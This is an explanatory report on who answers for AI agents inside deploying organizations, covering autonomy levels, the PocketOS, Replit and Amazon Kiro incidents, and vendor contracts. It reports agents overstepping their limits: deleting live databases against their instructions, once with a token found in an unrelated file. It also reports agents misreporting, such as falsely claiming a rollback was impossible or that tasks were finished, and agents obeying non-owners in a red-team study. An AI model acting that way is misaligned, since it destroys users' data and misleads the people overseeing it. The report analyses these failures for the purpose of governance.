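# Who is accountable for AI agents inside the organizations that deploy them

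## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans several steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools that let it, for example, edit a database, send an email, run code or issue a payment. Companies and public bodies use agents for programming, customer service and a growing share of office work. When an agent makes a mistake, the people who have to fix it, explain it and pay for it often work for different organizations. Regulators and legal scholars published a good deal on this problem in 2026, but they do not always use the same words for the same parties.

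A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. It buys the model and the agent platform from an outside vendor. The retailer's platform team (the technical staff who host agents and run shared controls such as logins, permissions and logs) keeps the agent running. The head of customer service is the agent's business owner, meaning she manages the process the agent carries out and decides what the agent is for. The agent may pay refunds of up to $200 without approval, and a person must approve anything larger.

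### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) gives a usable list of an agent's parts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote it for organizations that deploy agents. The model is the language model that interprets a request and works out what to do next. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits; the refund agent's instructions would include the returns policy. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside sources. A plain chatbot can have all of these parts, but an agent also has tools, which let the model write to files and databases, control devices or make transactions. Controls, such as access permissions and human approvals, restrict how the agent uses its tools, and logs record what it did.

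In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent slightly differently, into a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The agent works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, Claude transcribes the receipts, categorizes them and submits them. Anthropic writes that without tools, "Claude can read the receipt but not file it." If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

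The distinction between an agent's parts matters for accountability because different people supply and configure them. A well-trained model can still do damage through an overly permissive tool, and in that case the model's developer may be the wrong party to ask about it.

Giving an agent tools also removes the person who would otherwise make the final decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI system only analyzes and presents information, a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. In practice that human may start to rubber-stamp, and the paper leaves it to the employer to guard against this. Suppose the retailer had instead bought a drafting assistant that wrote "recommend refund, $180" on a clerk's screen. Anyone who later wanted to know why the money went out would start with the clerk who approved it.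 With the agent, no clerk approves the refund. The nearest thing to an approval is the decision, perhaps months earlier, to let the agent pay refunds of that size, made by someone who had never heard of this customer.

Some agent actions are also hard to undo. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on the views of governance practitioners, cites the irreversible deletion of a database as one example. One practitioner wanted a human to validate any change to machinery settings before an agent made it.

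### Action space and autonomy

Two settings, action space and autonomy, determine how much an agent can do unattended. Its action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions let it take. Its autonomy is the extent to which it can decide when and how to act without human approval.

An agent's action space depends on which systems it can reach (a sealed test environment, the organization's internal systems, outside services) and on whether it can only read from them or also write to them. An agent that operates a computer and browser directly has an unusually large action space, since it can do nearly anything a person could do by clicking and typing. An agent's autonomy depends partly on whether its instructions prescribe each step or leave the method to its judgment, and partly on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement.

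| Level | What the human does | The refund agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each step, however small |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk works alongside the agent and approves every payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | The agent pays up to $200 alone; a clerk approves larger sums |
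| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The agent pays any refund; staff check some of them later |

The levels draw on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's list has no counterpart to the consultant level, where the agent leads and turns to the user for expertise and preferences, as summarized in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). IMDA has also loosened the wording of the lowest level. The first version of its framework, from January 2026, had the human direct and approve every step. Since May, the human has had the smaller job of reviewing and approving steps that the agent comes up with.

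The retailer's agent is in the third row. But a level describes the whole arrangement, and nobody approves an individual refund of $180. "Agent operates, human approves" can therefore cover a lot of activity that no human sees, and how much depends almost entirely on where someone set the threshold.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by the model, from customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering,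 where people can test the result before they release it, so the sample is a weak guide to agents that pay out money.

The same research led Anthropic to describe autonomy as the combined result of the model, the user and the product. People who had used its coding tool for longer let more actions through automatically. So a deployer can record an agent's level of autonomy at launch and find months later that its staff have raised it, even though nobody has changed the agent.

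### The parties in the chain

A model developer trains the model. A platform provider supplies the software that others use to build and host agents, and a system provider sells finished agents. Tool providers supply the connections to other systems. The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own operations, and users are the people who work with the agent or deal with it. IMDA grouped platforms and finished agents together in January and separated them in May.

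One company can fill several of these roles. The retailer's vendor is both the model developer and the platform provider, and a retailer that builds its own agent is its own system provider. Here, "vendor" means any outside company that supplies the model, the platform or the finished agent. The EU's AI Act calls the supplier of an AI system its "provider".

"Deployer" is a more confusing term. The AI Act and IMDA use it for the organization that uses the system, as this report does. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and call the organization that then uses it the "user". They also add the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. If the refund agent sends money to the wrong account, the shopper who was owed it is a recipient.

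The deployer also includes several parties. Besides the platform team and the business owner, they are the executives who decide what agents may be used for, security staff, risk and compliance staff, internal auditors, and employees who rely on what the agent produces. IMDA outlines how duties might be divided among such teams, and many firms already divide their risk work into "three lines", with one running the business, one challenging it, and one auditing it.

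PwC Singapore, the professional services firm, supplied a working example for the framework. Its system of three agents writes first drafts of research sections for internal reports, and at least four groups have responsibilities for it. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A technical unit called the AI Factory builds and monitors the application, a technology risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

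### Causing, responsibility, accountability and liability

In ordinary speech "responsible" covers nearly everything. The UK's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, and what it means is that they can be fined. Four ideas need separating:

- Causing an outcome is contributing to its happening.
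- Responsibility is the duty to do a task, such as testing or monitoring an agent.
- Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, whoever did the task.
- Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone or be penalized for harm.

This report uses the definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which is about the institutions of the European Union. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Because the definition is narrow, it is useful for checking whether a policy assigns accountability. A policy document may state that customer service is accountable for the refund agent. By Bovens's standard, that statement assigns very little accountability if the document names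 no one to whom customer service must explain itself, or if a bad explanation cannot lead to consequences.

Now suppose the vendor replaces its model with a newer version. The old model correctly applied the retailer's extended holiday returns period, but the new one does not, and for two weeks the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed.

The vendor's change caused the refusals, though the retailer's wording of the policy may have contributed. The platform team was responsible for testing each new version before it went live, and it failed to meet that responsibility when it left out the holiday cases. The head of customer service neither changed the model nor tested it, but she is accountable because she has to explain to the retailer's executives why customers went without their money. If the customers are in the UK, the retailer as a company is liable. According to the CMA's *Complying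 with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business answers for an agent as it does for an employee, even if someone else designed or provides it. The retailer could face a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. The CMA's examples include almost the same fault, an agent that does not always take an extended returns policy into account.

Intuition is a poor guide to assigning accountability. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged an AI, its human user and its developer. Participants were willing to see the AI as a cause but still held the developer causally responsible. When the scenario included the developer, they rated the user as less causally responsible, while their judgments of the AI were largely unchanged. If managers reason the same way, how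 much blame one of them receives will depend on who else is being considered, which gives organizations a reason to assign accountability before anything goes wrong.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be useful to hold some AI agents themselves accountable. Under maritime law, a court can arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and the paper suggests that a court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds. But this argument depends on the agent having no owner, or none that anyone can find, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives the person who made it. The retailer's agent has an owner with a registered address, so making the agent accountable for refunds would mostly give the people around it something to blame.

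### Why accountability is hard to place

Part of the difficulty is an old problem that business ethicists call "many hands", in which an organization produces a bad outcome and no individual is clearly to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, whose behavior can depend on the developer's model, a system prompt, a user's request and the output of other agents and tools.

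When several agents are involved, ordinary record-keeping may not show which one started a task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on. The add-on calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent making the call, but not that the first agent started the task. Agents can also work against each other while each does what its owner wanted. IMDA imagines a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. If the retailer's finance department ran the second agent, a customer whose refund was offered and then blocked could complain to two business owners, and both could truthfully reply that their agent was working as intended.

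Accountability is also hard to assign because nobody fixes an agent's behavior in advance. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, a division that Reed and colleagues describe as goal autonomy and solution autonomy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias anticipated a version of this problem in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines whose actions no one controls well enough to be blamed for them.

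Reed and colleagues think that answering for an AI agent differs from answering for an employee, even though employers have always answered for some actions they did not foresee. An agent may confuse correlation with causation in ways a human colleague would not, and its tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways the firm cannot easily detect. It also cannot reliably explain its decisions, because a language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached the decision. This is a problem for the head of customer service, whose accountability consists largely of explaining what the agent did.

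Still, the gap is narrower inside a firm than the philosophical literature might suggest. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm done by systems of several agents, repeats a division of Matthias's gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. There may well be no one culpable for a particular wrong refund, but the retailer can appoint someone to answer for it, as firms do for many things their managers did not personally cause.

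However, appointing someone to be accountable for an agent does not give them knowledge of it. Model developers know of limitations and failure modes in their models, but not how customers will use the models. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, and could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Deployers know how they use the model but may not know the risks. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for this: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers may be unaware of the risks they have created, and some risks arise only when separately built components interact. In the case of the holiday refunds, the vendor could have known that the new model interpreted policies differently, and customer service knew that the holiday policy was about to matter.

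## Who controlled what when deployed agents caused damage?

Public evidence from three incidents in 2025 and 2026 is enough to trace how a coding agent came to delete live data or interrupt a service. The companies involved explained the incidents very differently, and in two of them the parties disagree about what happened as well as who was to blame.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

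The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a way to do so and found an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on a customer's account, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

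The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the same sequence of events. Abdelwahab writes that the token had the broadest of four levels of access, covering everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. He also concedes that people who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the older interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. By May 1, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. It also recovered the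 missing data. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

The two accounts conflict over how far customers could restrict tokens. Crane says they could not limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says they could limit one to a single project, or even to one environment within it, but he does not mention limits on what the token could do there. If there were no such limits, a narrower token would have protected the database only if it had no access to the database, and a token for managing the live product's domains may have needed access to the live product.

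Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and deferred the question of the model's responsibility. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Cursor had advertised guardrails against such commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had acknowledged in December 2025 that the mode meant to stop agents from making changes had a critical bug. Crane also contacted lawyers, though the damages he could recover would depend partly on the vendors' contract terms.

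Some social media users thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, as Information Age reported. The agent did have access, though Crane hadn't intended it, because a file it could read contained a working token. Crane also quotes Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS could have known that it needed a recent copy somewhere else.

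### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, which also hosted the app and its database. The agent deleted the database after Lemkin had been working with it for nine days, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in force at the time, and the agent had instructions to do nothing without human approval.

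The damage was possible because Replit had set up its platform so that an agent doing development work could also write to the production database, which held the live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit was also building a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. That suggests Lemkin had no setting to enforce his freeze and could only tell the agent about it.

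Lemkin blamed the product, asking how anyone could use it in production if it ignored orders. Masad largely accepted this criticism, and NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem.

Lemkin got his data back, but the agent lengthened the delay by telling him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. The rollback did work, and The Stack quoted Replit documentation that described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

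The Replit agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though the project was only nine days old. News outlets covered this "confession" at length, along with a similar one from the PocketOS agent, which listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The PocketOS agent's explanation may be accurate, but such explanations are unreliable, and the Replit agent was wrong even about something Lemkin could check. Server records and permission settings are better evidence of what happened.

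### Kiro and Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable". Neither the report nor Amazon's reply identifies the issue.

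Employees also said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval for the change, though they normally would have.

Amazon rejected the story, saying the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or someone had switched off the authorization request, in which case no person made the final decision.

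Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The newspaper reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, and quoted Amazon as attributing both incidents to user error. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had also told the newspaper that the earlier disruption did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

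"User error" is an odd description of a fault in access controls. Engineers who run an agent do not usually decide what their own roles permit or whether a change needs a second approver. The people who run shared controls normally decide that, and Amazon corrected those controls by requiring peer review for access to production systems. Amazon also has a commercial reason to blame something other than Kiro. Its position for outside customers is that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take", according to an AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The employees had a grievance of their own, because Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and was tracking whether they did.

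In a fourth case, also at Amazon, the AI tool changed nothing itself. The company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI. In that one, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw an early version of a document for an internal meeting that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. A person made the final decision in this case, but responsibility is still spread across the engineer, the tool, whoever should have updated the wiki, and whoever designed the systems that let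 the error spread.

The table lists what each party controlled. The infrastructure operator is the company that ran the systems where the damage occurred.

| Incident | Supplier of the agent or tool | Infrastructure operator | Deployer | Whom each party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor: the agent's guardrails. Anthropic: the model | Railway: what the token allowed, instant deletion, where backups sat | PocketOS: created the token, left it readable, had no recent backup elsewhere | Crane: Cursor and Railway. Railway: its own design, the broad token and the agent's reading of its task |
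| Replit, July 2025 | Replit: an agent that acted despite the freeze | Replit: no automatic separation of development and live data | Lemkin: the instructions, and the choice to use live data | Lemkin: Replit. Replit: largely itself |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon: Kiro and its default request for authorization | Amazon: roles and approval rules | Amazon: engineers who let the agent proceed | Employees: lack of intervention. Amazon: user error |
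| Amazon retail site, March 2026 | An AI tool that gave wrong advice | Amazon: systems that let the error spread | Amazon: the engineer and the outdated wiki | Amazon: user error and its own systems |

Amazon was the supplier, operator and deployer in the Kiro case. The public answer about who was accountable was the vaguest of the three main cases, even though no contract or company boundary complicated the question, because "user" does not identify which of Amazon's teams should have set the permissions differently.

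### When strangers give the orders

None of these incidents involved an outsider instructing the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when outsiders do. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant, and gave each one a virtual machine of its own, an email account and access to a chat server. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

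The study defines an agent's owner as the person who configures it and can revoke its permissions, and everyone else as a non-owner. The agents did not reliably tell the two apart. In the eleven main case studies, agents carried out non-owners' instructions, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. Some reported that a task was finished when the state of the system showed it wasn't. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, but did not properly verify that the secret was gone. Agents did resist some attempts to misuse them, and one refused to help fake emails.

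The paper treats responsibility for harm from such behavior as unresolved. It uses the word only for people and institutions, not for the agent, and several of them could be responsible. The model's provider shapes an agent's behavior through training and built-in limits, the owner shapes it through instructions and permissions, and a non-owner may make the request that leads to harm. The agent can also edit its own instruction files, so the instructions in force at that moment may not be the ones the owner wrote. According to the paper, its agents could handle subtasks alone but could not reliably recognize when they should defer to their owner, so the owner cannot count on the agent to ask.

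A company that puts an agent on its customer service line is in a similar position. The retailer's refund agent, for example, has one business owner and perhaps thousands of non-owners who can write to it, some of whom want money they are not owed. If one of them persuades the agent to pay, the head of customer service will have to explain the decision.

The study is evidence that these failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and gave the agents looser permissions than a careful company would. They also often had to step in to keep the agents running.

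### Rogue agent or misconfiguration?

Headlines about these incidents tended to say that an agent "went rogue", which is only partly accurate. The agents in the PocketOS and Replit cases did act against explicit instructions, and no person chose either deletion. But "rogue" also suggests that the agents escaped their limits, and they had not. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules without exceeding the access it had. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission has likewise objected to "anthropomorphizing" such tools. The word fits Kiro even less well, because neither account describes Kiro disobeying anyone.

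Saying that an agent went rogue also leaves out what happened before it started work. Crane had created the token, Railway had built an interface that deleted volumes instantly, and Replit had given an agent in development access to live data. If those facts are left out, the only remedy is a better-behaved model. Crane, criticizing his own vendors, writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the limits built into the tokens and interfaces so that they hold whatever the model does.

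Amazon's explanation, that a person misconfigured the access controls, has the opposite weakness. It explains the agent's access but not what the agent chose to do with it. PocketOS's token sat harmlessly in its file until an agent went looking for credentials. An ordinary script uses the credentials its author gives it and does not search other files for better ones. Amazon is right that an engineer with too broad a role could have deleted the same environment by hand, but that engineer would have decided to delete a live system and could have been asked why.

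"A person misconfigured it" also implies that a correct setting existed and that someone failed to choose it. As far as the public record shows, Lemkin had no such setting. Crane did choose an overly broad token, but Railway admits that the process for doing so was unclear. Blaming the configuration tends to put the fault on whoever last changed the settings, usually someone at the deployer, and to excuse whoever designed the defaults.

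In the PocketOS case, several changes would each have prevented the loss or kept it small. The agent could have asked before deleting anything. Crane could have kept the token where the agent could not read it, or kept a recent backup with another company. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it already did for people using the dashboard. Because any one of these would have been enough, it makes more sense to ask who knew about a weakness and could have fixed it than to look for a single cause. That test counts against Railway, which had built both deletion routes and needed only about a week to make them consistent for all its customers. It also counts against PocketOS, because keeping a second backup required no knowledge of AI.

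### How these cases became public

These incidents became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment when the agent deleted his data. Crane wanted publicity and invited reporters to contact him. Amazon's employees talked to a newspaper. The deletion of a database is also sudden and easy to describe. An agent that underpays thousands of refunds by a few dollars each might do more harm in total without anyone writing about it.

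Public reports can also be wrong about the cause. In October 2026, reports spread that a rogue agent had deleted a season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). "The AI did it" is now believable enough to spread without much evidence, so an organization could use it as a convenient excuse.

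Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security products for AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The two collections count different things, and neither total gives a failure rate without the number of tasks that agents completed over the same period. Anthropic's study sampled a known number of tool calls, but it did not establish how many were mistakes.

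## What do vendors answer for, and what passes to the customer?

If an agent goes wrong, what the deployer can recover from its vendor depends mostly on their contract. Under vendors' standard terms, the customer usually takes responsibility for what the agent does, while the vendor answers for a short list of failures and caps what it will pay for them. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small retailer buying an off-the-shelf agent usually has to accept the standard ones.

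### The terms that divide the risk

A warranty is a promise about the product, and if the product falls short of it, the vendor has broken the contract and the customer can claim for its loss. Software vendors often promise that a service will work as its documentation describes, but that promise may not cover every mistake an agent makes. For example, if the documentation describes a tool for setting refund rules and the tool works, the vendor may not be in breach when the model grants a refund because it misread a shopper's message.

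An indemnity is a promise to pay for another party's defense and any damages when an outsider brings a claim against them. Vendors commonly indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, for instance if a publisher sues the retailer because the agent reproduced the publisher's text. That indemnity wouldn't cover a shopper's lawsuit over a missing refund, which the retailer would have to defend alone. Customers also give indemnities and may have to defend the vendor.

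Vendors usually cap their total liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A separate clause normally excludes whole categories of loss. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, including lost profits from a mispriced product, regulatory fines, lost customers and deleted databases. Many technology contracts exclude most of these.

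Under the acceptable-use duty, the customer promises to follow the vendor's rules about what the service may be used for. A customer that breaks the rules can lose its indemnity, and the vendor can suspend the service. Some vendors also remove the cap on the customer's liability for this kind of breach, so the customer may have to pay more than the vendor ever would.

In the holiday refunds case, the retailer would complain that the vendor's new model read policies less accurately than the old one. Unless the vendor had promised a level of accuracy, the retailer would struggle to find a warranty that covered this. The indemnity would not cover customers' claims, and the vendor would probably argue that any regulatory fine was an excluded loss.

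### How three vendors treat an agent's actions

AI contracts are largely about "output", a word that suggests text someone will read before using it. Several vendors now apply the term to an agent's actions.

Sierra sells customer service agents, so its terms are the closest match to the refund example. Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) counts "automated responses, actions or suggestions" as output and requires the customer to evaluate output, as appropriate for its use, "before relying or acting on it". That rule is sensible for a draft reply, but a refund is paid before anyone can evaluate it unless the customer has added an approval step.

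Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026), which apply to agents that contact people first, for example to make a sales offer, are more realistic. Customers acknowledge that these agents act "without human review of each individual action". If an action follows the customer's configuration, the customer is treated as having authorized it, and any offer the agent makes counts as the customer's own. The customer must also defend Sierra against third-party claims about these contacts, except to the extent that Sierra broke the agreement or ignored a recorded opt-out.

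The authorization clause does not cover an agent that departs from its configuration. If an agent configured with a $200 limit paid $2,000, the retailer would not count as having authorized the payment. But to recover the money, the retailer would still need to show that Sierra's platform had failed to work as documented.

OpenAI addresses agents most directly, in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13. A section on agentic features makes the customer responsible for the actions agents take on its behalf and for their transactions. The customer must also set appropriate limits, review what agents do, and provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

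Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, by contrast, do not mention agents' actions. They define outputs as "responses generated by the Services" and make the customer responsible for all activity under the customer's account. The narrower definition fits the way developers use a model directly, where the model returns a request to call a tool and the developer's own software controls whether the call runs. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms does define "Actions" and makes the user responsible for all of them.

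| | Sierra | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | Part of "output", which the customer must evaluate | Customer responsible, including for transactions | Not mentioned; customer responsible for all account activity |
| Promise that the service matches its documentation | Yes | Yes, as of May 2025 | No |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims about the platform, but not about output | Intellectual property claims about the service and output, with exceptions | Intellectual property claims about the service and output, with exceptions |
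| Cap on the vendor's liability | Twelve months' fees, or double for some security incidents | Twelve months' payments, as of May 2025 | Twelve months' fees |

The warranty and cap entries for OpenAI come from the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers. A newer version took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the contract, includes a machine-written summary that describes the same cap.

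All three companies exclude their intellectual property indemnities from their liability caps. That helps customers in a copyright dispute, but none of these indemnities covers a payment to the wrong person or a deleted record. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* remove the indemnity and limit liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI also excludes its beta services from any indemnity.

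Other vendors use similar wording. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also counts actions as output in its *Master Services Agreement*. AWS makes customers responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of its AI services, so the customer would also be responsible if the refund agent stopped issuing refunds.

### What the retailer could recover

Suppose the retailer pays its vendor $120,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. A fault leads the agent to refund goods that nobody returned, and the retailer loses $2 million before anyone notices. That is 10,000 refunds at the agent's $200 limit. The retailer can recover at most $120,000, or 6% of the loss, and bears the other $1.88 million.

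Doubling the cap would let the retailer recover at most 12% of its loss. To recover all of it, the retailer would need a cap of nearly 17 times its annual fee.

Even 6% is optimistic, because the cap only matters if the retailer has a valid claim. The retailer must show that the vendor broke a promise and that the contract does not exclude that kind of loss. It might succeed for the refunds, but probably not for sales it lost while the agent was offline.

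Timing can also lower the figure. Sierra counts the fees the customer paid in the twelve months before the first event that led to the claim. If that event happens after three months, a retailer that pays monthly has paid $30,000, which is 1.5% of the loss.

This kind of cap depends on the agent's price, which has little to do with how much damage the agent can do. If competition halved the annual fee to $60,000, the most the retailer could recover would fall to 3%, although the agent could still pay out as much as before.

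### The terms for coding agents

The companies behind coding agents put much the same responsibility on their users. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen policy documents for nine coding tools, as available on February 12, 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership, liability and the use of customers' data. The providers generally gave users the rights to generated code and made them responsible for checking it.

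The vendors differed more in how much legal risk they passed on. Replit required users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of the platform. Cursor required users to defend it against claims arising from unauthorized use, violations of law or content they had submitted. OpenAI offered enterprise customers an indemnity for output, but not if they had disabled or ignored its safety features. Anthropic capped its liability to consumers at $100 or the amount they had paid, whichever was greater.

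Treude mainly criticizes these documents for treating delegation to an agent as just another way of using a tool. They give a programmer who accepts one suggested line the same responsibility as one whose agent rewrites half a project overnight. He also found that the tools rarely display these duties where developers work, so many users see them only when they create an account. Most of the documents are general or consumer terms, however, and a large company may have signed something different.

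*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares vendors' terms with their product documentation. Under Cursor's terms from August 2026, users who switch on automatic execution of code assume "all risks" of doing so, explicitly including data loss. A customer that had this feature on and lost a database the way PocketOS did would already have agreed to bear the loss, at least in relation to Cursor.

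Cursor also makes users responsible for evaluating the code its product suggests, while offering a feature that can approve low-risk changes without a person. Users who rely on this feature probably remain responsible for the evaluation. But Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation of the four tools they studied that would record whether the user had done the evaluation the terms require. After a failure, a company could have proof that the change was approved but no proof that anyone had evaluated it.

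GitHub's terms treat individual users and large customers differently, for reasons that are unclear. Individual users must review, test and validate output before they use it. The three documents for large customers that Farrag and Saber searched contained no such duty, though one made the customer "solely responsible" for any agent it creates. The general law may still require large customers to check output.

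### Are these contracts worse than ordinary software contracts?

Contracts for ordinary software also favor the seller, but AI contracts seem to promise the customer even less. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, written for CodeX, Stanford's center for law and technology, discusses figures from TermScout, a company that assesses how fair contracts are. Only 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. Only 17% of AI vendors committed to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary online software vendors.

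The figures for liability caps are much closer, with 88% of AI vendors and 81% of ordinary software vendors capping their liability. Mack argues that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms, but these percentages cover only how many vendors have a cap, not how low the caps are. She also doesn't give the date of the data or the number of AI contracts, so it is hard to tell how meaningful the seven-point gap is.

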